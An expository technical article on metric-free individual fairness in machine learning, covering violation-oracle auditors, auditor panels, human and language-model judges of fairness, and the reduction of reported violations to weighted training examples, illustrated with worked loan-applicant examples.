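# Individual fairness without a similarity metric: violation oracles, counterfactual pairs and reductions to supervised learning

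## Individual fairness and the missing similarity metric

Individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar predictions. It applies to systems that score or sort people, such as those that lenders, courts and universities use. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the requirement its standard mathematical form, which depends on a similarity metric, a function d(x, x') that measures how different two individuals are for the decision at hand. For most decisions nobody has such a function, and a good deal of later research tries to do without one.

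### The definition, with three loan applicants

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a probability of approval: 0.80 for Amira, 0.55 for Ben and 0.45 for Carla. Suppose too that somebody has supplied distances on a scale from 0 to 1. Amira and Ben have nearly the same income, debts and repayment record, so d(Amira, Ben) = 0.05. Carla defaulted on a loan last year and stands at 0.40 from both of them. Individual fairness limits each gap in approval probability to the corresponding distance:

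|π(x) − π(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair x, x'

where π(x) is the probability that x gets the loan. The gap between Amira and Carla is 0.35, which is within 0.40, and the gap between Ben and Carla is only 0.10. But Amira and Ben are 0.25 apart, five times what their distance allows. The bank can raise Ben, lower Amira or do some of both; the definition leaves that choice open.

Dwork and colleagues write the condition more generally as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where M maps each person to a probability distribution over outcomes and D measures how far apart two distributions are. This is a Lipschitz condition, which here means that two people's outcome distributions can be no further apart than the people themselves are under d. When there are two outcomes and D is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, the condition becomes the inequality above.

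Probabilities matter here because a classifier that outputs only yes or no produces gaps of 0 or 1. Any two applicants at a distance below 1 would then need the same answer, and a chain of such pairs would force one answer on the whole pool. Randomisation lets approval fall off gradually from strong applicants to weak ones, but according to lecture slides from Duke University, the fairness holds only before the draw. Of two identical applicants, each with a 0.6 chance of approval, one may get a loan and the other may not.

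Given d, the lender chooses its own loss function and looks for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues show that this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. They expected the metric to come from outside, for example from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and to be open to public dispute.

### What group fairness leaves open

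Most research on fair algorithms compares groups rather than individuals. Bechavod's (2020) talk on *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* uses loans to illustrate the usual rules. Statistical parity means approving the same fraction of male and female applicants. Other rules equalise error rates across groups, such as the probability of approving someone who will default. These rules are easy to check because they require only group labels and counting.

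Group fairness criteria also constrain only averages. If Amira and Ben belong to different groups of a hundred applicants each, and the bank approves sixty from each, parity holds whichever sixty it picks, so the bank can approve Amira and reject Ben. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious case, in which a firm selects unqualified members of a minority to justify refusing the group later. In their innocent case, the strongest students of a minority go into engineering while the strongest of the majority go into finance. An employer who recruits finance graduates from both groups in equal proportion then misses the minority's strongest students.

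The failure also occurs in the other direction. In another of their examples, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine tenths of its members fall into a cluster with low credit scores, alongside an equal number of people from the majority. If a lender shows a better loan offer to everyone in the high-score cluster, 90% of the majority sees it but only 10% of the minority does. This violates no individual fairness constraint, because the two clusters are far apart in the metric. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen disparities between groups.

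Whether that outcome is unfair depends on what went into d. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) gives the example of a bank in this position. If the bank attributes women's weaker applications to structural disadvantage, it can build an adjustment into the metric, and some men will then complain of losing loans to less qualified women. If it holds applicants personally responsible for the difference, it leaves the metric alone. Either way, the metric encodes the bank's moral decision. The Duke slides point out that every classifier is fair under some d. The definition therefore rules out no classifier until someone chooses a particular d.

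### Why the metric is hard to get

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying access to a metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested starting from measures already in use, such as credit scores, or paying a panel of experts to state distances for selected pairs, but conceded that a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. Fifteen years later, Olson, Deng and colleagues still describe the metric as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide adoption (*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, 2026).

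One difficulty is that people do not think in distances. We made up the 0.05 between Amira and Ben, and even a loan officer with thirty years' experience would have to make up a number. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people often cannot spell out their idea of fairness but can recognise particular cases of it. Comparisons are easier to give than numbers, so Olson and colleagues ask experts only whether one person is more like a second or a third, then fit a metric to the answers.

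People also disagree about who is similar. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people can reasonably understand it in several incompatible ways, and concludes that any practical measure of it will probably lack validity. In *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), ten annotators judged pairs of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a reoffending dataset widely used in fairness research. For 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, they said only whether a risk tool should treat the two people similarly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, their agreement was 0.549 for one population and 0.512 for the other. This is moderate agreement on a yes-or-no question about a short profile card, and asking for a number would probably not have produced more.

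People can disagree even about which features should count. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) studies this by showing crowdworkers pairs of defendants who received very different risk scores, although a candidate similarity function rates them as highly similar, and asking whether the difference is fair. If the crowdworkers often say it is, the function probably omits a feature they care about or includes one they don't.

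A true metric obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Human judgments of similarity may violate this rule. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) gave the example that Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. He acknowledged that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality. Later experiments by Tversky and Gati, summarised in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013), found statistically significant violations under an added assumption about how distances combine. Loan applicants could show the same pattern if Amira resembles Ben in income and Ben resembles Dev in repayment history, but Amira and Dev have nothing in common.

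Judgments that violate the triangle inequality are a problem for anyone trying to fit a metric, since no metric can reproduce them exactly. They matter less for the fairness constraint itself. Dwork and colleagues note that their basic definition requires only that d be non-negative, symmetric and zero between a person and themselves. Approval probabilities are numbers, so the differences between them obey the triangle inequality whatever the judge thinks. If the approval probabilities of Amira and Ben may differ by at most 0.1, and those of Ben and Dev by at most 0.1, then those of Amira and Dev can differ by at most 0.2, even if the judge put them 0.9 apart. Shah states the general rule that the effective limit on any pair is the length of the shortest path through the individual constraints. Inconsistent judgments therefore still define a solvable problem, though a stricter one than the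 judge intended.

When practitioners lack a similarity metric, their audits usually compare each person's prediction with those of the nearest neighbours in the data, according to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026). This implicitly uses a metric that depends on how the data happen to encode and scale features such as income and age.

### Three substitutes

Some researchers try to learn the metric from human answers, as Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019). The methods covered here skip that step and use less detailed information.

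After the model predicts approval probabilities for a batch of applicants, an auditor, also known as a violation oracle, names a pair whose treatment is too different or reports that there is none. The auditor can be a person or a program. For the three applicants above, it would name Amira and Ben without having to say how similar they are. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, build their method on such reports, which arrive in each round of learning. Their mathematics still contains a function d, but d need not obey the triangle inequality, and the learner never sees it.

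Elicited pairs are collected before training. Jung and colleagues show stakeholders the files of two people, without predictions, and ask whether the two should be treated equally or one should do at least as well as the other. A loan officer might have judged that Amira and Ben should be treated equally months before the bank had a model.

Counterfactual pairs avoid the need to compare two real people. The developer changes "male" to "female" in Ben's file, leaves the rest alone, and penalises the model during training if its answer changes. A related idea, counterfactual fairness, defines the change through a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else about the person. The only human judgment is the designer's decision, made once, that this attribute should make no difference. That decision covers Ben and his edited copy, but not Ben and Amira, whose files differ in a dozen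 small ways.

### Working vocabulary

All three approaches borrow from learning theory, and a handful of terms recur.

A policy, written π, is a randomised classifier, such as a mixture of ordinary classifiers. For example, if one rule approves incomes above 30,000 and another approves incomes above 40,000, a bank that chooses between them by flipping a fair coin approves an applicant earning 35,000 with probability 0.5.

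The tolerance α is added to the distance, so a pair is in violation when |π(x) − π(x')| > d(x, x') + α. Amira and Ben, with a gap of 0.25 and a distance of 0.05, are in violation at α = 0.10 but not at α = 0.20. Dwork and colleagues set α to zero, while *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) allows a small constant. Shah tried to measure what people will accept by asking two panels of thirty to judge gaps in risk score between defendants presented as similar. The median gap at which a respondent was as likely to accept as to object was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel. The evidence for a difference between the panels is weak, but both figures suggest a tolerance of a few percentage points.

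Regret is a learner's total loss over a sequence of decisions minus the loss of the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight from some comparison class. A learner that makes 130 mistakes where the best fixed policy would have made 110 has a regret of 20. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows like the square root, a learner might make 10 extra mistakes over 100 rounds and 100 over 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Bechavod and colleagues compare their learner with policies that are fair in every round, so their regret doesn't include any accuracy those policies lose by being fair.

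The penalty weight, C or λ, sets how many errors one unit of unfairness counts as. For example, one model might make 10 errors and have a total excess gap of 0.4, while another makes 11 errors and has no excess. At C = 2 their totals are 10.8 and 11, so the first model is chosen because its total is lower. At C = 5 the totals are 12 and 11, so the second model is chosen.

A reduction translates a new problem into one that existing algorithms can solve. Suppose a mistake on one applicant should count three times as much as a mistake on any other. The bank can put three copies of that applicant into the training data, and its existing algorithm will then minimise the weighted error without any change to its code.

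In this setting, the old algorithm is an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes labelled or weighted examples and returns the best classifier in a given class. If the class consists of income cut-offs, the oracle returns the cut-off with the lowest weighted error on the examples. For richer classes, such an oracle is an idealisation. Jung and colleagues note that finding the best classifier is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, and in their experiments they use a fast heuristic instead. A method is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time given such an oracle.

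The word "oracle" has two unrelated senses in this literature. A violation oracle, often a person, judges fairness. An optimisation oracle is software that fits classifiers and contains no information about which individuals are similar. It is safest to call the first an "auditor" and to write "optimisation oracle" in full.

### The constant prediction

A bank that gives every applicant the same probability satisfies every constraint of this kind, since all the gaps are zero. Dwork and colleagues observe that a fair classifier therefore always exists. Jung and colleagues, and later Bechavod and colleagues, include a constant classifier in the class so that the constraints can always be satisfied. But fairness constraints alone don't pick out a useful classifier, so the objective must also include accuracy.

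The accuracy measure also has to be the right one. Shah took a model trained on COMPAS and shrank all its scores towards one half, to a tenth of their original spread. The share of similar pairs in violation fell from 22% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 0.6809 because no score crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a court that acted on the threshold would have treated every defendant exactly as before. Only the Brier loss, the average squared distance between score and outcome, got worse. It rose from 0.2113 to 0.2439, compared with 0.25 for scoring everybody at one half.

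Bechavod and colleagues' objective does reflect this kind of shrinking, because it includes the policy's expected error. An applicant who would repay adds 0.1 to the expected number of mistakes if the policy approves them with probability 0.9, and 0.46 if that probability shrinks to 0.54.

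## What the auditor sees and reports

Gillen, Jung and colleagues introduced the auditor in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018). They imagined a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but could not write down a similarity metric. After each round of a lender's decisions, the regulator points out applicants whom the lender treated too differently. This role requires a lot of the regulator, and later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the requirements.

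### A regulator who lists every violation

Gillen and colleagues set the problem up as a linear contextual bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round k applicants arrive, each with n numerical features such as income and debt. The lender assigns each of them a probability of receiving the round's only loan, draws one, and sees how that loan turns out. Expected profit is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, but the lender doesn't know the weights and never finds out what the other applicants would have earned it. (The method also extends to several loans per round.)

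The individual fairness constraint applies only within a round. If Amira applies in March and Ben in April, their chances may differ by any amount. Gillen and colleagues wanted the lender to be free to improve on choices it made before it knew anything about the metric. They also point out that if the constraint applied across rounds, in some cases no lender could keep both regret and violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

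After each round, the regulator returns every pair whose gap exceeds their distance. Gillen and colleagues assume that these distances are Mahalanobis distances, d(x, x') = ‖Ax − Ax'‖, which are computed by multiplying each applicant's features by a fixed matrix A and taking the straight-line distance between the results. The matrix might give small differences in income a lot of weight and differences in postcode none.

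Under this assumption, the squared distance is a linear function of the n² entries of the matrix AᵀA, so with ten features at most 100 unknown numbers determine the distance between any two applicants. A complaint about one pair therefore helps the lender estimate the distances between all other pairs. The lender guesses the distances, calculates the most profitable probabilities that respect its guesses, and waits for the list. If a pair appears on it, the lender's guess for that pair was too large, but if the pair's gap equals the guessed limit and the regulator doesn't object, it wasn't.

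For a fixed scale of A, Gillen and colleagues prove that the number of violations larger than ε is at most of order k²n² log(n/ε), regardless of the number of rounds T. They measure regret against a lender who knows the profit weights and the distances and never breaks the constraint. This regret is at most of order k²n² log(n/ε) + k³εT + n√T, up to logarithmic factors. The middle term grows in proportion to T if ε is fixed, so they set ε to 1/(k³T). Regret then grows like √T, the best possible rate, and violations grow like log T, which only doubles when T rises from a thousand to a million.

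These strong guarantees depend on demanding assumptions about the regulator. In a batch of 50 applicants, the regulator must judge all 1,225 pairs without error, and those judgments must follow a Mahalanobis distance.

### One pair is enough

Bechavod and colleagues keep the regulator, whom they call an auditor, and drop most of these demands. Their auditor receives a batch of k individuals, x₁ to x_k, together with the policy π, and looks for an ordered pair such that

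π(x_i) − π(x_j) > d(x_i, x_j) + α

The auditor's output is one such pair, or nothing if there is none. When several pairs qualify, the auditor may name any of them.

A fourth loan applicant, Dev, joins the three from before. The approval probabilities are 0.80 for Amira, 0.55 for Ben, 0.45 for Carla and 0.30 for Dev, and the tolerance α is 0.10. The auditor's implicit distances are 0.05 between Amira and Ben, 0.10 between Ben and Dev, 0.90 between Amira and Dev, 0.30 between Carla and Dev, and 0.40 between Carla and either Amira or Ben.

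| Pair | Gap in probability | Limit (d + α) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, Ben | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Amira, Carla | 0.35 | 0.50 | none |
| Amira, Dev | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| Ben, Carla | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |
| Ben, Dev | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Carla, Dev | 0.15 | 0.40 | none |

Gillen and colleagues' regulator would have to return both pairs, "Amira, Ben" and "Ben, Dev". Here the auditor needs to report only one of them. The auditor lists the person with the higher predicted probability first, so "Amira, Ben" means that Amira's probability is too high compared with Ben's. The bank could infer the order from its own predictions. Whichever pair the auditor reports, the bank incurs a fairness loss of 1 for the round, the same as if all six pairs had been in violation.

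These distances break the triangle inequality, since Amira and Dev are 0.90 apart while the route through Ben is only 0.15 long. Bechavod and colleagues allow this because they require only that d is non-negative and symmetric. They also let the auditor and the distances change from round to round. A loan officer might audit in March and a consumer advocate in April, or the same loan officer might audit both times but change her mind in between.

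The auditor has to see the policy's probabilities rather than individual decisions. Suppose a bank flips a fair coin between a rule that approves only Amira and a rule that approves only Ben. Each has a 0.5 probability of approval, so the policy treats them identically. But only one of them gets the loan, so an auditor who saw only that outcome would report a violation every time. This is a problem for algorithms that can draw classifiers from their policy but cannot compute its probabilities. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), Bechavod has the learner draw many classifiers and show the auditor their average predictions.

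Under these weaker assumptions d is arbitrary, so a complaint about Amira and Ben carries no information about Carla and Dev, or even about Amira and Ben next month if the auditor has changed. The learner therefore cannot map out the distances. Bechavod and colleagues' learner only learns to attract fewer complaints, and their guarantee allows the number of violations to grow as a power of T, whereas Gillen and colleagues' bound grows only logarithmically.

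Gillen and colleagues ended their paper by asking what would happen if the feedback identified only some violations, or if it was not consistent with any metric. Bechavod and colleagues answer both questions. Gillen and colleagues also asked about a regulator who says only whether the batch contains a violation, without identifying it. Bechavod and colleagues' model does not cover this case, because the learner needs to know which two predictions to move closer together.

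### Panels and the pivotal auditor

In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) doubt that stakeholders would agree on any one person to trust with these judgments, and think they would more readily accept a representative panel. Their panel has m members and reports a pair when at least a fraction γ of them object to it. With five members, a report requires one objection at γ = 0.2, three at γ = 0.6, and all five at γ = 1. A bank can vary γ to trade accuracy against fairness without changing the members' task.

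Bechavod extends this to any monotone rule. The panel decides whether to report a pair using only the objections to that pair, and an extra objection never cancels a report. For example, the panel could report a pair if auditor 3 objects or if at least four of the five auditors object, a rule that no value of γ can express. "Report if exactly one member objects" is not monotone, because a second objection would cancel the report.

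Such rules look as though they could make the analysis much harder, but Bechavod proves that they don't. For any given pair, a monotone panel behaves exactly like one of its members. An example with the rule about auditor 3 shows why. Suppose the five auditors hold these distances:

| Pair | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 | Auditor 4 | Auditor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, Ben | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
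| Ben, Dev | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With α kept at 0.10, suppose the gap between Amira and Ben widens from zero. Auditor 2 objects once the gap passes 0.12, auditor 5 at 0.15, auditor 3 at 0.22, auditor 1 at 0.30 and auditor 4 at 0.45. Nobody withdraws an objection as the gap grows, so only six of the 32 possible combinations of votes can occur on this pair, from no objections to all five, adding one auditor at a time in that order.

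Since the rule is monotone, once the gap is wide enough for the panel to report the pair, the panel also reports it at every wider gap. The votes change only when another auditor objects, so the gap at which reporting starts must equal one auditor's threshold. For Amira and Ben, it is auditor 3's threshold, 0.22. The panel reports them exactly when auditor 3 objects, which makes auditor 3 the pivotal auditor for this pair. Changing the policy changes only the gap, and changing α moves every auditor's threshold by the same amount, so neither affects who is pivotal.

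The argument works for any panel and any monotone rule, apart from two degenerate cases. If the panel reports nothing even when every auditor objects, Bechavod adds an imaginary auditor who never objects and makes that auditor pivotal. The second case, a rule that reports pairs no auditor objects to, can be set aside.

The pivotal auditor can differ from pair to pair. For Ben and Dev, auditor 3 is the most lenient of the five, so the panel reaches four objections before auditor 3 objects. Auditor 5 is the fourth to object, at a gap of 0.28. Both gaps in the batch above were 0.25, so this panel would report Amira and Ben but not Ben and Dev. Under a simple majority rule, the pivotal auditor is always the one with the median distance.

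A learner can therefore treat the panel as a single auditor whose distance for each pair is that of the pivotal member. This combined distance may violate the triangle inequality even if no member's does. Suppose one auditor considers Amira and Ben alike and Dev different, a second considers Ben and Dev alike and Amira different, and a third considers all three alike. Each view is consistent, but a majority considers Amira and Ben alike, Ben and Dev alike, and Amira and Dev different. Bechavod and colleagues' method can accommodate this panel because it does not require a true metric.

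### Why most panel members must list everything

An auditor working alone can report one pair and stop, but only some members of a panel can. Suppose three auditors decide by majority, and all of them object to the treatment of Amira and Ben. Each also objects to one other pair: Ben and Dev for the first auditor, Amira and Carla for the second, and Carla and Dev for the third. If each may report only one pair and picks the other one, three different pairs get one vote each. The panel then reports nothing, even though all three auditors object to the treatment of Amira and Ben. Bechavod compares this to Condorcet's paradox, the voting problem in which sensible individual preferences fail to combine into a sensible collective one.

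To prevent this, members must report every pair they object to, unless they have a veto, meaning that their objection alone is enough for a report. In the rule above, auditor 3 has a veto and can stop after finding one objectionable pair, but the other four must check every pair in the batch. Four applicants make six pairs and fifty make 1,225, so this requirement brings back much of the work that Bechavod and colleagues had spared their single auditor.

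### What the auditor never reveals

When the auditor names Amira and Ben, the bank does not learn the size of the violation. It knows that the gap was 0.25 and α is 0.10, so it can deduce that the distance is below 0.15. If the distance is 0.14, reducing the gap to 0.24 would satisfy the auditor, but if it is zero, the gap has to fall to 0.10.

For the same reason, the bank cannot tell whether the auditor would have faulted a different policy. In Bechavod's example, the auditor complains about predictions of 0.8 and 0.4. A policy with a wider gap in the same direction would also have been at fault, but the learner doesn't know whether one with a narrower gap would have been. Even after the last round, the learner may not know which policies would have been fair throughout. Bechavod notes that this feedback is less informative than bandit feedback, in which a learner at least observes the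 size of the loss for the action it took.

When the auditor reports a pair, the bank also learns nothing about the other pairs in the batch, because the auditor may stop after finding one violation. If the report is "Amira, Ben", the bank can't tell whether Ben and Dev were acceptable. If the auditor reports no violation, the bank learns that all six pairs were acceptable, and that they would also have been acceptable under any policy that left every gap in that batch the same or smaller. The next two sections explain how algorithms learn from such limited reports.

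### What counts as an unreliable auditor

In the formal model, an auditor cannot make a mistake. Overlooking a violation counts as using a larger distance in that round, and complaining without good reason counts as using a smaller one. Because the distances may change every round, almost any sequence of reports fits some auditor. The only exception is a complaint about a gap of α or less, which the bank can detect from its own predictions and discard.

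The theorems therefore hold for careless auditors too, but guarantee less. "Few violations" means few violations that these auditors noticed, and the learner's accuracy is only guaranteed to be close to that of the best policy that would have satisfied every auditor in every round. The more erratically auditors complain, the fewer such policies there are, and in the extreme case only constant predictions are left. Whether the method is useful depends on how people actually judge, which is an empirical question.

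### How far people agree

No published study appears to have run the full protocol with real people, who would search each batch for an unfair pair while a learner updates on their answers. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) comes close. It collected feedback from 58 lay users on the fairness of loan predictions and retrained models on that feedback. Another study by the same researchers showed participants how their feedback was changing the model's fairness as they gave it. Jung and colleagues also enforced people's judgments in a model, but collected those judgments in advance.

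Other studies have asked people something like the auditor's question about pairs that the researchers picked. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, 234 participants each judged 14 pairs of similar defendants. They rated the difference in predicted risk as fair 54% to 58% of the time, depending on which details the profiles showed. These percentages alone don't prove that participants disagreed, since everyone might have accepted the same eight pairs, but their written reasons do conflict. Some thought it fair to rate a younger person as riskier, because younger people are less mature and have more years left in which to offend. Others thought that an older defendant's worse record might be decades old and should not count.

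Shah measured how far the two panels of thirty agreed on whether gaps in risk score were acceptable. Agreement was 0.40 in the Black panel and 0.43 in the white panel. On the same scale, it was just over 0.5 among the annotators who judged only whether two people were similar. The comparison is loose because the tasks and respondents differed, but an auditor has to judge both whether two people are similar and whether the gap between their scores is acceptable.

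Individual tolerances varied widely as well. For each respondent, Shah estimated the largest gap below which that person accepted at least 90% of differences. The middle half of these estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.10 in the Black panel and from 0.035 to 0.178 in the white panel. A bank that replaced one auditor with another could easily face a limit several times as strict.

Agreement probably depends on the task too. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), annotators judged pairs of comments that differed in the demographic group they mentioned, and mostly confirmed that a toxicity filter should treat both comments alike. The paper warns that people might agree much less about other applications.

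A panel can resolve disagreements between its members, but it still misses violations that none of them notice. In the studies of defendants, researchers chose each pair and showed it to the participant. An auditor with fifty loan files has to find the pair first, and nobody seems to have measured how often people succeed.

### Language models as judges

A language model is an obvious candidate for the auditor because it could compare all 1,225 pairs without the fatigue that might affect a person. Researchers already use such models to judge fairness, though mostly not by comparing people.

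In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), Hall, Subbiah and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label 255,000 steps of other models' written reasoning as biased or unbiased. They then trained an even smaller model, the Fairness Reward Model, to predict those labels, and used its scores to give less weight to biased lines of reasoning when combining several into one decision. On COMPAS, this cut the gap in false positive rates between African-American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without loss of accuracy. This result measures fairness between groups. The judge model is never shown two defendants side by side, and the model it judges could reason flawlessly about each and still give them very different scores.

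To check the labels, three of the researchers each labelled 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels 75% of the time, while the humans matched each other 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) counts it as low, below 0.3 on the scale that corrects for chance. The two descriptions are compatible. GPT-4o-mini marked 79% of all steps unbiased, and if the humans did so at a similar rate, the two would agree on about 67% of steps by chance. Agreement of 75% would then be only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

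GPT-4o-mini tended to flag any step that mentioned a demographic group, even when the step only repeated a fact from the question. It also missed implicit bias and accepted stereotyped details that the reasoning model had invented. An auditor that made these errors would report harmless cases and miss some serious ones.

Newer models and tighter definitions help. Ramineni and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label specific behaviours in reasoning, such as an unsupported assumption about a group. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.64 to 0.84 for four behaviours and 0.30 to 0.46 for two others. The researchers dropped two more behaviours, for which agreement was even lower. *AccessEval* (2025), which tests for disability bias, used language models to score whole responses, and the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86.

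People can also agree with a model partly because they have seen its output. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, annotators reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the model judge, this time seeing its label and explanation, and found many of its labels acceptable. The explanations may have been good or merely persuasive, so a bank that wants an independent check on a model auditor should collect human judgments before showing annotators the model's output.

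*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on how to divide scarce goods. The models' answers favored stricter fairness constraints than people's did and changed with the framing of the problem, and fine-tuning on current datasets did little to bring them closer to people's answers. If the same held for loan applicants, a model auditor would treat the distances between applicants as smaller than people judge them to be. It would report violations more often, and the bank would have to make its predictions more similar across applicants than a human auditor would require.

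## Turning reported violations into training examples

Ordinary learning algorithms learn from individuals with labels, such as an applicant who repaid, so they cannot use a report that the policy favours Amira too much over Ben. Bechavod and colleagues turn the report into labelled examples by adding copies of Amira's file to the training data, labelled as though she had defaulted, and copies of Ben's, labelled as though he had repaid. An existing algorithm then learns from the enlarged data, and the bank doesn't need to know how similar the two applicants are.

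### The protocol and its two losses

Learning takes place over T rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The bank deploys a policy π, based on what it learned in earlier rounds.
2. A batch of k applicants arrives. Each has a label, 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default, which the bank does not know yet.
3. The auditor looks at the policy's predictions for the batch and reports one pair (x₁, x₂), with the favoured person first, or reports nothing.
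4. The bank learns the labels and the report, and updates its policy.

In the basic model, an adversary may choose each batch of applicants after seeing the policy, so the applicants need not be a random sample. The model is less realistic about labels, because it assumes that the bank eventually learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The bank incurs two losses per round. The misclassification loss is the expected number of mistakes in the batch. An applicant who would repay adds 1 − π(x) to it, and one who would default adds π(x). The fairness loss is 1 if the auditor reports a pair and 0 otherwise. Bechavod and colleagues want both the bank's regret on the misclassification loss and its total fairness loss to grow more slowly than T.

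Bechavod points out that either goal is easy to reach alone, since a standard online algorithm handles accuracy and a constant prediction never violates fairness. But the bank cannot run the two side by side and blend their outputs, partly because the auditor comments only on policies the bank has deployed.

### A combined loss

The fairness loss is hard to minimise directly, because the bank cannot infer from a report on one policy whether the auditor would have objected to another policy with a narrower gap.

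Bechavod and colleagues therefore replace the fairness loss with a penalty that the bank can compute for any policy. When the auditor reports (x₁, x₂), the combined loss of a policy π is

expected mistakes on the batch + C × (π(x₁) − π(x₂) − α)

where C is the penalty weight. When the auditor reports nothing, the combined loss is just the expected mistakes.

Suppose the bank's policy gives Amira 0.8 and Ben 0.4, and the auditor reports the pair. With C = 50 and α = 0.1, the penalty is 50 × 0.3 = 15. For a policy that gives both 0.6, the penalty is 50 × (−0.1) = −5. The negative value is not a problem, because the algorithm only compares policies with each other. For the same reason, the −α term makes no practical difference, and Bechavod and Roth omit it.

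The penalty is also linear, so choosing between two classifiers by coin flip gives a penalty halfway between theirs. The fairness loss is not linear, because a coin flip between two unfair classifiers can be fair. Standard online algorithms need linearity to compete with the best randomised policy rather than only the best single classifier.

### Why the distance cancels

The proof compares the bank's policy with a fair competitor, which it holds to a slightly stricter standard. The auditor reports a pair only when the bank's gap exceeds the distance by more than α + ε, while the competitor's gaps must be at most the distance plus α in every round. Without the margin ε, the auditor might report a gap only slightly wider than the competitor's, and the report would then provide almost no evidence about which policy was better.

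Suppose the auditor reports (x₁, x₂). Write π for the bank's policy and π* for the competitor. Then

π(x₁) − π(x₂) > d(x₁, x₂) + α + ε

π*(x₁) − π*(x₂) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + α

Subtracting the second line from the first removes d and α. The bank's gap is wider than the competitor's by more than ε, so its penalty is larger by more than Cε. This holds for every distance at which the auditor would have objected.

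In the example, let ε = 0.1. The bank's gap between Amira and Ben is 0.4 and its penalty is 15. The auditor's distance must be below 0.2, or the auditor would not have reported the pair.

| Distance | Auditor objects to gaps above | Competitor's gap is at most | Competitor's penalty is at most | Bank pays more by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
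| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

The bank doesn't know which row it is in, but in every row its loss is at least Cε = 5 higher than the competitor's. The argument applies to each round separately, so the distances may change between rounds and don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

The next step is to add up the rounds. In a round without a report, the difference in combined loss is simply the difference in mistakes. In a round with a report, it is the difference in mistakes plus at least Cε. If V is the number of rounds with a report, then

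Cε × V + accuracy regret ≤ combined-loss regret

An algorithm with low regret on the combined loss therefore has low accuracy regret, since Cε × V cannot be negative. Bechavod and colleagues point out that the guarantee is sometimes stronger. If the auditor reports many violations, the bank must have been more accurate than the best fair policy, or the left-hand side would be too large. The same fact makes V harder to bound.

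### From a report to a hundred examples

The combined loss contains a penalty term that ordinary classification algorithms are not built to handle, so Bechavod and colleagues express it as classification errors on extra examples. When the auditor reports (x₁, x₂), they add C copies of x₁ labeled 0 and C copies of x₂ labeled 1 to the batch.

A policy approves x₁ with probability π(x₁), and each approval counts as a mistake because the copies have the label 0. The expected number of mistakes on those copies is C × π(x₁). On the copies of x₂, each rejection is a mistake, so the expected number is C × (1 − π(x₂)). Together they come to

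C π(x₁) + C (1 − π(x₂)) = C (π(x₁) − π(x₂) − α) + C (1 + α)

The first term on the right is the penalty, and the second is the same for every policy. The difference between two policies' combined losses therefore equals the difference between their numbers of mistakes on the enlarged batch, so a policy's regret is the same under either measure.

With C = 50, the model is expected to make 50 × 0.8 = 40 mistakes on Amira's copies and 50 × 0.6 = 30 on Ben's, a total of 70. If Amira and Ben had the same predicted probability, the total would be 50 regardless of its value. Equalising the two predictions therefore lowers the added loss by 20, the same amount as the penalty falls, from 15 to −5.

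Bechavod and colleagues require C to be at least (k + 1)/ε. For a batch of four and ε = 0.1, the minimum is 50, so one report adds 100 examples and the batch grows from 4 to 104. A smaller ε lets the bank compare itself with a wider range of fair policies but makes the batch larger. At ε = 0.01, the minimum C is 500 and the batch grows to 1,004 examples.

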